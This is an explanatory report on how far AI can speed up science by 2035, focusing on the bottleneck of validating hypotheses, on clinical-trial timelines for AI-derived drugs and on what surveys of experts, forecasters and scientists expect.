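The table uses invented figures. A hypothesis costs $10,000 in researchers' time without AI and $100 with it. People's hypotheses are right one time in ten. AI's are right equally often in the third column and one time in a hundred in the last.

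| Cost of one check | People | AI, 1 in 10 correct | AI, 1 in 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100,100 | $1,100 | $11,000 |
| $10,000 | $200,000 | $101,000 | $1.01 million |
| $1 million | $10.1 million | $10.0 million | $100 million |

Where checking a hypothesis is cheap, AI cuts the cost of a result by a factor of about 90, and even unreliable AI cuts it by a factor of nine. When a check costs $10,000, AI only halves the cost of a result, and unreliable AI makes it five times as high. When a check costs a million dollars, making hypotheses cheaper saves almost nothing. Progress in fields with expensive checks therefore depends far more on better hypotheses than on more of them.

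Mathematics is among the fields where results take the least effort to check. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, so mathematicians can let AI make thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that works. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and they have to understand the result before they can build on it. Terence Tao has warned that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to a surplus, which will probably cause "proof indigestion".

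Computer science is nearly as favourable, because researchers can test an algorithm by running it. Codreanu told Gamble that such fields can complete the whole research cycle on a computer, although large simulations are expensive and good data and benchmarks are often scarce.

In chemistry and biology, checking an AI prediction usually means running an experiment, and a new medicine must then go through clinical trials. Even good predictions may do little to change this. Hill and Stein found that scientists still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold, using its predictions as an aid. They found no sign so far that early drug development had shifted toward the proteins AlphaFold made accessible.

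Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. When testing an idea requires a new instrument of the most expensive kind, validation has to wait for funding and construction. Benjamin Jones names particle physics as a field that may speed up only modestly even with superintelligent AI. AI can search data already collected by existing telescopes and accelerators, and may find things that people missed. But a theory that only a larger collider could test will still be untested in 2035, because CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider would not start operating until the 2040s.

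## Medicine to 2035: how trials limit the pace

Testing whether a drug works in people takes up most of the time between the idea for it and its sale. The industry keeps unusually good records. Companies register their trials publicly and regulators date every approval, so a forecaster can estimate fairly closely how many drugs found with AI could reach patients by 2035.

### From target to approval

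A drug project usually begins with a target, typically a protein that researchers believe drives a disease. The researchers look for molecules that act on the target, test them on cells and animals, and take the best candidate into human trials. If the trials succeed, the company asks a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, to approve the drug.

| Step | Main question | People | Usual length | Share that succeed |
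|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | several months | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it beat the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 55% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | none | about 10 months | 92% |

The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The trial sizes and lengths are the FDA's, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Multiplying the four success rates gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market:

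0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 6.7%

Companies therefore start about 15 Phase I programmes for every one that ends in approval.

The steps in the table add up to less than eight years even at their longest, but clinical development as a whole takes longer. It took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive of the research company IQVIA. Much of the difference is time between trials, when companies analyse results, decide whether to go on and find hospitals for the next trial. Recruiting patients also became slower in 2025, taking 16.3 months, up from 14.9. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* found that companies' Phase III trials kept getting longer over those years.

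*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 14 years from the first idea to launch, of which 8 to 10 are clinical. The work before trials, where AI has helped most, therefore takes roughly five years. If AI halved that, the whole path would shrink from 14 years to 11.5, a speed-up of 1.2 times.

Schuhmacher and colleagues also found a much higher success rate than Norstella. The 18 large companies they studied tested 2,092 drugs between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 first approvals, and the companies' success rates averaged 14.3 per cent. The rates differ partly because Norstella counts each disease a drug is tested against as a separate programme, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once. A drug that succeeds against one disease and fails against three others is therefore one success in four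 by Norstella's method and one in one by theirs. A forecast of new drugs should count drugs, so the commonly cited 10 per cent is reasonable and slightly cautious.

Success rates can also change a lot without AI. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found that the overall rate fell from 11.2 per cent in 2005 to 5.2 per cent in 2013 and then began to rise. If AI-derived drugs succeeded twice as often as the average drug from earlier years, that would therefore be weak evidence that AI had helped, unless other drugs tested at the same time did worse.

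### Approvals and Eroom's law

Companies launched 53 new drugs in the United States in 2025 and 270 over five years, an average of 54 a year, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Launches lag approvals slightly, but the totals are close. The FDA's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024, a count that leaves out vaccines and gene therapies.

The number of new drugs has held up only because companies spend far more on each one. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the total fall at about 80-fold. At nine years per halving, an 80-fold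 fall takes 57 years, so the figure covers 1950 to about 2010. Bloom and colleagues' drug data show a partial recovery after 2007.

Eroom's law is a reason for caution about AI because drugs per dollar fell even as the early steps of drug research improved enormously. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) lists an 800-fold improvement in combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many molecules at once, and a billion-fold improvement in DNA sequencing. Scannell and colleagues thought one reason for the fall was that a new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, and designing molecules faster doesn't solve it. OpenAI, which sells AI to drug researchers, expects AI to do better because it can also help choose targets and run trials.

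### AI-derived drugs in trials

No regulator keeps a list of drugs found with AI, and companies use the label loosely. In some projects AI proposed both the target and the molecule, while in others it only helped screen molecules against a known target. Haque and Sai-Palm made the most careful count in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract for a 2026 cancer conference. They found 117 such drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase I and eight Phase II. Looser counts reach about 175.

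The looser counts are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. One rises from about two dozen in late 2023 to more than 173 in early 2026, a sevenfold increase. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an earlier study that found 75 AI-discovered molecules had already entered trials by 2023. Much of the apparent increase may come from differences in what each count includes.

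The best-known success rates for AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such molecules had succeeded in Phase I, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. The Phase II success rate was about 40 per cent, based on only ten completed trials (BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*).

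| Phase | AI-discovered molecules | 95% interval | All drugs, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 47% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 28% |

The Phase I result is clearly better than the recent average, but less remarkable compared with 2006 to 2008, when Norstella reports that more than 75 per cent of all drugs passed Phase I. Ten Phase II trials are too few to tell whether AI helped, did nothing or did harm.

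Newer data show a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compared small companies' AI-enabled programmes with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, a much higher rate than for the others, but they did no better in Phase II. Too few had completed Phase III to analyse, and industry-wide success rates had not changed.

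This pattern makes sense because Phase I mostly tests the molecule itself, while Phase II tests the theory that acting on its target will help patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with suitable drug properties but can't yet predict whether hitting a given target will help patients. Even the Phase I advantage may come partly from the choice of projects, since many AI companies work on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely however the molecule is designed.

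If AI raises Phase I success to 75 per cent and changes nothing else, the chance of approval rises from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent. To double the original 6.7 per cent, AI would have to get 94 per cent of drugs through Phase I, or also raise success rates in the later phases.

### Rentosertib and the other late-stage candidates

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is further along in development than any other drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from 11 to 186 millilitres, so the true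 gain could be large or close to zero.

Insilico gave rentosertib to the first Phase III patient on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The company plans to enrol the last of 320 patients by November 2028, treat each for 52 weeks, have results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). A Beijing hospital leads the trial, so the first approval may be Chinese, and forecasters have to specify which regulator's approval counts.

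Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and reached Phase I less than 30 months later. If it keeps to its schedule, the clinical stage will have taken more than eight years, about as long as for any other drug. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI speeds up the work before trials, but that after that the company moves at the same pace as everyone else.

Under a looser definition, other drugs are ahead. Generate:Biomedicines used AI to engineer GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, and began a Phase III trial in December 2025. The company plans to enroll about 1,600 people. The FDA is already reviewing zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, and should decide in early 2027. Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. If the FDA approves it, the question "Will an AI-discovered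 drug win approval by 2030?" could resolve yes or no, depending on its criteria.

AI-derived drugs have also failed for ordinary reasons. DSP-1181, which Exscientia designed with AI, entered trials in 2020 but did not meet its study's criteria, and its developer dropped it. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 proved ineffective in 2023. Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921 in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind's parent company founded to build on AlphaFold, had not treated any patients by mid-2026 and had moved its target for first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

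### A forecast of approvals by 2035

A drug that takes ten years to get from trials to approval, the 2025 median, had to enter trials by the end of 2025 to be approved by the end of 2035. Half of successful drugs take less time, so a drug that enters trials later could still be approved by then.

| Years from first trial to approval | Latest start |
|---|---|
| 10 | end of 2025 |
| 8 | end of 2027 |
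| 6 | end of 2029 |
| 5 | end of 2030 |

A company that picks a new target today and works as fast as Insilico would reach its first trial in mid-2029. That would leave six and a half years until the end of 2035, much less than most drugs need to get from first trial to approval. Most AI-derived drugs approved by 2035 will therefore be ones already in trials.

| Chance of approval | Basis | Eventual approvals from 117 drugs |
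|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | all programmes, 2014–2023 | 8 |
| 10% | commonly cited rate | 12 |
| 14.3% | large companies, per drug | 17 |
| 20% | twice the common rate | 23 |

Some of these approvals will come after 2035. Suppose the 117 drugs entered trials evenly from 2021 to 2026, and successful drugs take 6 to 14 years to win approval, with every duration equally likely. About three-quarters of the approvals then come by the end of 2035. That is 9 approvals at the ordinary success rate and 17 at the doubled one.

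Drugs not yet in trials add to this. The 117 drugs imply that about 20 new ones enter trials each year. On the same assumptions about timing, drugs that enter from 2027 to 2029 produce as many approvals by 2035 as 0.56 years of entrants would produce eventually. That adds one approval if 20 drugs enter a year and 10 per cent succeed, or 17 if 150 enter a year and 20 per cent succeed. If the time from entering trials to approval also falls by a fifth for every drug, candidates that enter as late as early 2031 can be approved by 2035.

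| Scenario | From drugs in trials now | From later drugs | Total by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success, 20 new drugs a year | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Doubled success, 150 new drugs a year | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| The same, with a path one-fifth shorter | 22 | 41 | 63 |

The last row is generous, since nobody can shorten trials that have already finished.

If the United States approved 54 new drugs a year, it would approve 486 over the same nine years. Ten AI-derived approvals would be 2 per cent of that total, 34 would be 7 per cent and 63 would be 13 per cent. Even if all 63 were additional, the acceleration factor for new drugs would be only 1.13. But many would replace other drugs, because companies have limited money for trials and compete for the same patients. If the tenfold rate of discovery that Amodei expects in biology carried through to approvals, there would be more than 500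 new drugs a year.

The forecast leaves out AI's contribution to drugs not labeled AI-derived. By 2035 almost every drug company will probably use AI somewhere in its research, and the label may no longer distinguish one drug from another. The total number of approvals would then be a better measure of AI's effect. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 new drugs a year worldwide over the next five years, compared with 79 in 2025, so it doesn't foresee a surge before about 2030.

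### What could shorten the path

The FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI. Even an instant decision would now save only about ten months, so larger savings have to come from the trials and the gaps between them.

Faster recruitment is the most promising way to shorten trials. If a drug goes through three trials and each takes 16.3 months to enrol, recruitment takes about four years in total. AI can search medical records for suitable patients, and halving recruitment time would save about two years. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut clinical timelines by more than 20 per cent, which also comes to about two years and probably includes much of the same saving.

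Companies can also run phases together. In a seamless trial, researchers go from one phase to the next under a single plan, without stopping to set up a new study. In an adaptive trial, they use early results to drop weak doses or change the number of patients. During the pandemic, BioNTech and Pfizer combined phases to test their vaccine. They began testing it on people in April 2020 and had emergency authorisation in the United States by December. Few diseases allow trials to move that fast. The companies had more than 40,000 volunteers, and the virus was spreading so quickly that enough of them fell ill within months to show that the vaccine worked.

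A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. In 2019 Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated that surrogates shorten cancer drug trials by about eleven months on average. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. In November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a drug not derived from AI, for one form of lung cancer because it had not initially extended survival (Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*). Two weeks later, another trial showed that the drug delayed the progression of lung cancer when combined with chemotherapy, but its effect on survival remained uncertain (Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*).

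| Change | Approximate saving |
|---|---|
| Instant FDA review | 10 months |
| Surrogate endpoint instead of survival (cancer) | 11 months |
| Recruitment twice as fast in three trials | 24 months |

Together these would shorten a ten-year path by almost four years, to a little over six. A drug could then enter trials as late as autumn 2029 and still win approval by the end of 2035. No drug is likely to get all three savings in full.

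Simulation could matter more in the long run. Researchers are combining chips containing living human cells with "digital twins", computer models of an organ or a patient. These could replace some animal tests and help choose doses, and good enough models of individual patients could reduce how many people have to take a placebo. To replace a Phase II trial, a simulation would have to predict whether a drug works against a disease whose causes scientists often don't fully understand. AI has not yet shown that it can do this, since its results in Phase II have been ordinary.

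Better predictions would help even if every trial took as long as before. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase II from 28 to 56 per cent, companies would need between seven and eight Phase I programmes per approval instead of 15. The same trial budget would produce about twice as many drugs. This would increase the number of approvals more than all the time savings in the table would.

### What biology fixes

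Some trials are slow because the events they count are rare. If a trial needs a certain number of deaths or heart attacks to give a clear answer, the waiting time after recruitment is roughly:

years = events needed / (patients × yearly risk)

If a trial needs 300 events and each patient has a 10 per cent yearly risk of one, 1,000 patients will produce them in about three years and 3,000 patients in about one. Spending more to enrol more patients can therefore shorten such trials, provided that enough patients exist and recruiting them doesn't take longer than the time saved.

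Enrolling more patients doesn't speed up a trial when the effect itself is slow. Insilico will follow its patients for 52 weeks because their lungs decline over months and years. The same applies to side effects that appear only after long use. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia in healthy fifty-year-olds might take decades, however quickly AI designed it.

Ageing, which Zhavoronkov ultimately aims to treat with drugs like rentosertib, is the hardest case. Insilico chose rentosertib's target partly by using "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical traces in the body. A clock that responded to a drug within months could make a good surrogate endpoint. But researchers would first have to show that people whose clocks slow also live longer, and in healthy adults that would take far longer than the nine years left to 2035.

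## What experts, forecasters and scientists expect

Forecasters can learn from trial records how long drug development takes, but they have to rely on judgement about whether regulators will accept an ageing clock or how capable AI will be in 2032. Several organisations now survey experts on such questions. Their results differ partly because they asked different people about different kinds of progress.

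### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has questioned the same group about AI roughly once a month since mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. About sixty superforecasters and a thousand members of the public answer the same questions. Some of the superforecasters finished in the top 2 per cent of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and others earned the title from Good Judgment Inc, which hosts open tournaments.

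Most LEAP questions have resolution criteria, so the institute can score the answers later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it a 2 per cent chance scores 0.0004.

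The panel's second round of questions, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, was about science. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Physicists, biologists and mathematicians had no category of their own, so the expert answers come mainly from people who know AI and its effects rather than people who work in the fields it may change.

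| Question | Year | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| | 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| | 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that are "AI-engaged" | 2030 | about 30% | 15–50% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 5% | 2–10% |
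| | 2040 | 25% | 10–50% |

Only the first question is about discoveries. The second measures how widely researchers use AI, and the third measures discoveries in use.

The forecast for papers implies much faster growth than in the past. About 3 per cent of papers in the three fields were AI-engaged in 2022, so reaching 30 per cent by 2030 means doubling every 2.4 years. Between 1985 and 2022 the share doubled only every ten to twelve years. As some panel members pointed out, part of the increase from 2022 had surely happened by the time of the survey. Others expected a low figure because the measure relies on abstracts, and once everybody uses AI, authors may no longer mention it there, just as they don't mention using a computer.

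The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about AI-discovered drugs, which is unusual. Their median forecast for these drugs' share of sales in 2040 was 45 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among experts and 15 per cent among the public. Many panel members who gave high figures thought AI would be a standard tool by 2040, in which case most new drugs would count as AI-discovered even if the total number of new drugs stayed the same. Sales are also uneven, so one very successful drug could raise the share greatly.

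### How Dan Mayland reached 2, 40 and 80 per cent

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he gave AI a 2 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, 40 per cent by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2040.

Mayland began with the wording of the question. "Substantially" helping means that five mathematicians who specialise in the problem would call AI's part original, important and probably impossible without AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. Someone therefore had to publish the solution by the end of 2025 for it to be recognised by the end of 2027. The survey closed in mid-September, three and a half months before that deadline. Mayland called the chance negligible and was pleased to find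 the two-year rule, because it let him forecast almost zero and improve his eventual Brier score.

For the later dates, his evidence was a base rate he considered low and test results he found hard to interpret. Competition problems and even the hardest benchmark questions take far less sustained thought than a Millennium problem. But he also recalled Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers and vice versa, so he tried not to assume that a problem must be hard for a machine because it had defeated mathematicians for a century.

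The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that a solution might be about a year and a half away. Mayland then had to judge how far to trust the head of a company talking about its own work. Finally, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had proved wrong and asking why. He decided that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

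His figure for 2030 is about twice the median for both the experts and the superforecasters, which was just over 20 per cent. He suspected that others had given less weight to Hassabis or more to the Clay Institute's rules, or had never seen Hassabis's remark. According to LEAP, panel members with high forecasts often cited the remark, while those with low forecasts generally did not mention it or dismissed it as company talk. One of the low forecasters quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was nowhere near contributing anything serious to these problems.

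The waiting rule makes it possible to check whether the experts' median answers fit together. A 20 per cent chance of recognition by the end of 2030 means a 20 per cent chance of publication by the end of 2028, which was 3.3 years after the survey:

yearly rate = −ln(1 − 0.20) / 3.3 = 0.068

chance of publication by the end of 2025 = 1 − exp(−0.068 × 0.29) = 2%

At a constant rate, the right answer for 2027 would have been 2 per cent, the same as Mayland's. If AI was improving, the answer should have been even lower. The median expert said 10 per cent, so many experts probably overlooked the rule or did not think it would apply.

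The same calculation gives a rate of 0.069 a year between the end of 2028 and the end of 2038. That is almost the same as the earlier rate, and about 1.8 times the 0.039 a year at which people had solved the problems since 2000. The experts' medians therefore imply a modest acceleration and no further gain in the 2030s. Individual experts may have expected more acceleration than this, because when experts disagree about the rate, their combined rate can stay steady even if each of them expects the rate to rise.

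Mayland's figures imply a rate of 0.155 a year up to 2028 and 0.110 a year afterwards. The drop makes sense given how much he relied on Hassabis's remark, even though he expects AI to keep improving. If nobody had published a solution by the end of 2028, the remark would have been wrong, and the problems would look harder than Hassabis had suggested.

Mayland forecast less progress than the experts on driverless cars. He expected them to provide 2.2 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3 per cent. He thought regulators and manufacturing would hold the cars back city by city. His two answers differ mainly because of how much has to happen outside the computer, as do the forecasts for mathematics and medicine.

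### What the panel expected in 2026

Some later rounds of LEAP on other subjects also bear on the pace of science. In April and May 2026 the panel repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, using statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Level 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Three-quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

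The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The experts predicted when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance that it will happen by 2039. This implies a 20 per cent chance by 2039, and less by 2035. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their century of progress when AI does as much research as people do, which may require less capable AI than this definition does. Still, most of the panel would probably expect that century to begin too late to finish by 2035.

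These dates look late compared with the trend in METR's time horizon. Half the experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success only in 2030 or later, while the median superforecaster said 2028. On 8 May 2026, a few days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from there, which would take until early 2027 at a doubling time of 196 days, the slowest of METR's estimates. The experts either expected the trend to slow sharply or did not extrapolate it.

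The panel had made a similar error before. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so that score means five correct answers, and one lucky solution would have added almost seven percentage points. But an earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three larger benchmarks.

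In June and July 2026 the panel forecast health under slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these medians for experts:

| Measure | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
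| American life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

American life expectancy rose by 13 years in the 77 years before 2023. Over the next 77 years, the experts expect it to rise by another 6 years if AI progresses slowly and 16 if it progresses rapidly. The gain with rapid progress would be 2.7 times the gain with slow progress, but only 1.2 times the past gain. That is far slower than a century of medical progress in a decade. One reason is that discoveries have to reach people. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would greatly reduce deaths from the three infectious diseases in the near term, because they attributed those deaths mainly to poverty and weak health systems.

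### A threefold acceleration of AI progress

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether AI that does AI research could triple the pace of AI progress. They asked 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters.

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

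The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The medians were much closer, at 20.5 and 18 per cent, when participants imagined that AI had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about what would follow if it did.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences for society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The two groups still disagreed when the forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI progress. Many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would keep faster AI progress from having such effects.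 This is the same disagreement as the one over bottlenecks in research.

With only eight experts, one changed answer could move the median noticeably, and METR describes the results as only suggestive. METR later estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by the autumn of 2026. That makes the superforecasters' 8 per cent look low, although they were asked about a threefold acceleration, and the estimate covers only one company.

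### OpenAI's survey of scientists

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI asked scientists to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and to say how much sooner it would come with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 250 people answered. Seventy-two per cent expected to save at least three years, and 21.6 per cent seven to ten. About half chose three to six years, according to 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

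If a discovery takes ten years without AI and arrives g years sooner with it, then:

acceleration factor = 10 / (10 − g)

| Discovery arrives sooner by | Share of respondents | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| no time at all | 2.4% | 1 or less |
| less than 3 years | 25.6% | 1 to 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 years | about 50% | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| 7 to 10 years | 21.6% | 3.3 or more |

The median respondent expected AI to speed up discovery by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5. Amodei's range of 5 to 20 corresponds to saving 8 to 9.5 years out of ten, so at most about a fifth of these scientists agreed with him. The well-publicised 98 per cent who expect AI to speed up discovery include everyone who expected to save even a few months.

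These factors are averages over the whole wait. If AI's help starts from nothing today and grows steadily, the factor must reach about 1.9 when the discovery arrives at the end of the seventh year to save three years, or 5.7 at the end of the third year to save seven.

The respondents may have reached their answers by extending their experience with individual tasks. Liao and colleagues found that their most common reason for expecting faster discovery was faster completion of research tasks. Respondents estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. If every step towards a discovery sped up that much, ten years of work would take 5.3 years. The saving of 4.7 years is in the middle of the range they chose most often. But if half of the ten years is spent on things AI does not speed up, such as waiting for equipment or patients, the discovery takes 5 + 5/1.9, or 7.6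 years, and the saving falls to 2.4 years. When asked what limits their work, 52 per cent of respondents chose lack of time or staff, which AI may ease, but 44 per cent chose lack of funding, which it does not.

The sample is a larger problem than the arithmetic, because all the respondents had applied for free access to an advanced version of ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI. One of the report's three authors is a paid contractor at OpenAI and the other two are affiliated with it. With 250 respondents, the sampling error on the 72 per cent is about six points either way, but that does not account for differences between people who sign up for ChatGPT and people who do not. If enthusiasts like these made up a tenth of all scientists, and 30 per cent of the others expected to save three years, the figure for all scientists would be 34 per cent.

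Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted by 许, doubts the estimates of time saved because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly. A METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025 supports this. Experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Newer tools help programmers much more, but people may still misjudge how much.

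The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Codreanu and colleagues asked scientists how many hours AI saved them, and the average was nearly seven a week. If the work done in a 45-hour week would take 1.9 times as long without AI, the saving would be about 40 hours. OpenAI's respondents may have been heavier users, and they may have been thinking only of the work they do with AI, but the gap is so large that the wording probably explains part of it.

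### How wording changes the answer

A survey by AI Impacts shows how strong this effect can be. In October 2023, the group asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50 per cent date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same, yet they were 69 years apart. Perhaps "occupation" made the researchers think of whole jobs, including the parts that are hard to list. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060.

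LEAP gave its expert panel a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario of general AI progress for 2030. The first report of the results stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that the rapid scenario would fit best. The blogger titotal showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that LEAP had instead asked the experts what percentage of its own members would choose that scenario in 2030.

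These can have very different answers. Suppose, using titotal's numbers, that someone sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't:

expected share = 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

The best answer is 36 per cent if the institute scores by squared error and 20 per cent, the more likely of the two outcomes, if it scores by absolute error. Someone who answered 23 per cent and made the same assumptions about the panel would see only a 4 per cent chance of rapid progress. Many participants probably answered the simpler question by mistake, and one superforecaster said so publicly. Nobody can tell how many did, so the 23 per cent can't be used as a probability.

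The institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that it can score the forecasts in 2030 by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. It added that none of the report's five main findings depended on this question. titotal accepted both points but recommended first asking people directly what they believe, then adding questions that can be scored.

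Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less than that had no scenario to choose, and such an ambitious slow option may have raised everyone's idea of normal progress. The panel's later health forecasts also depend on how the institute describes slow and rapid progress.

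Some of the spread in the forecasts comes from different readings of the questions rather than different views about the future. This can happen even when a question has careful resolution criteria. On the Millennium problems, panel members with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI as substantial, while those with low forecasts used the stricter definition. On drugs, one panel member asked whether using random forests, a statistical method much older than chatbots, would make a drug count as AI-discovered.

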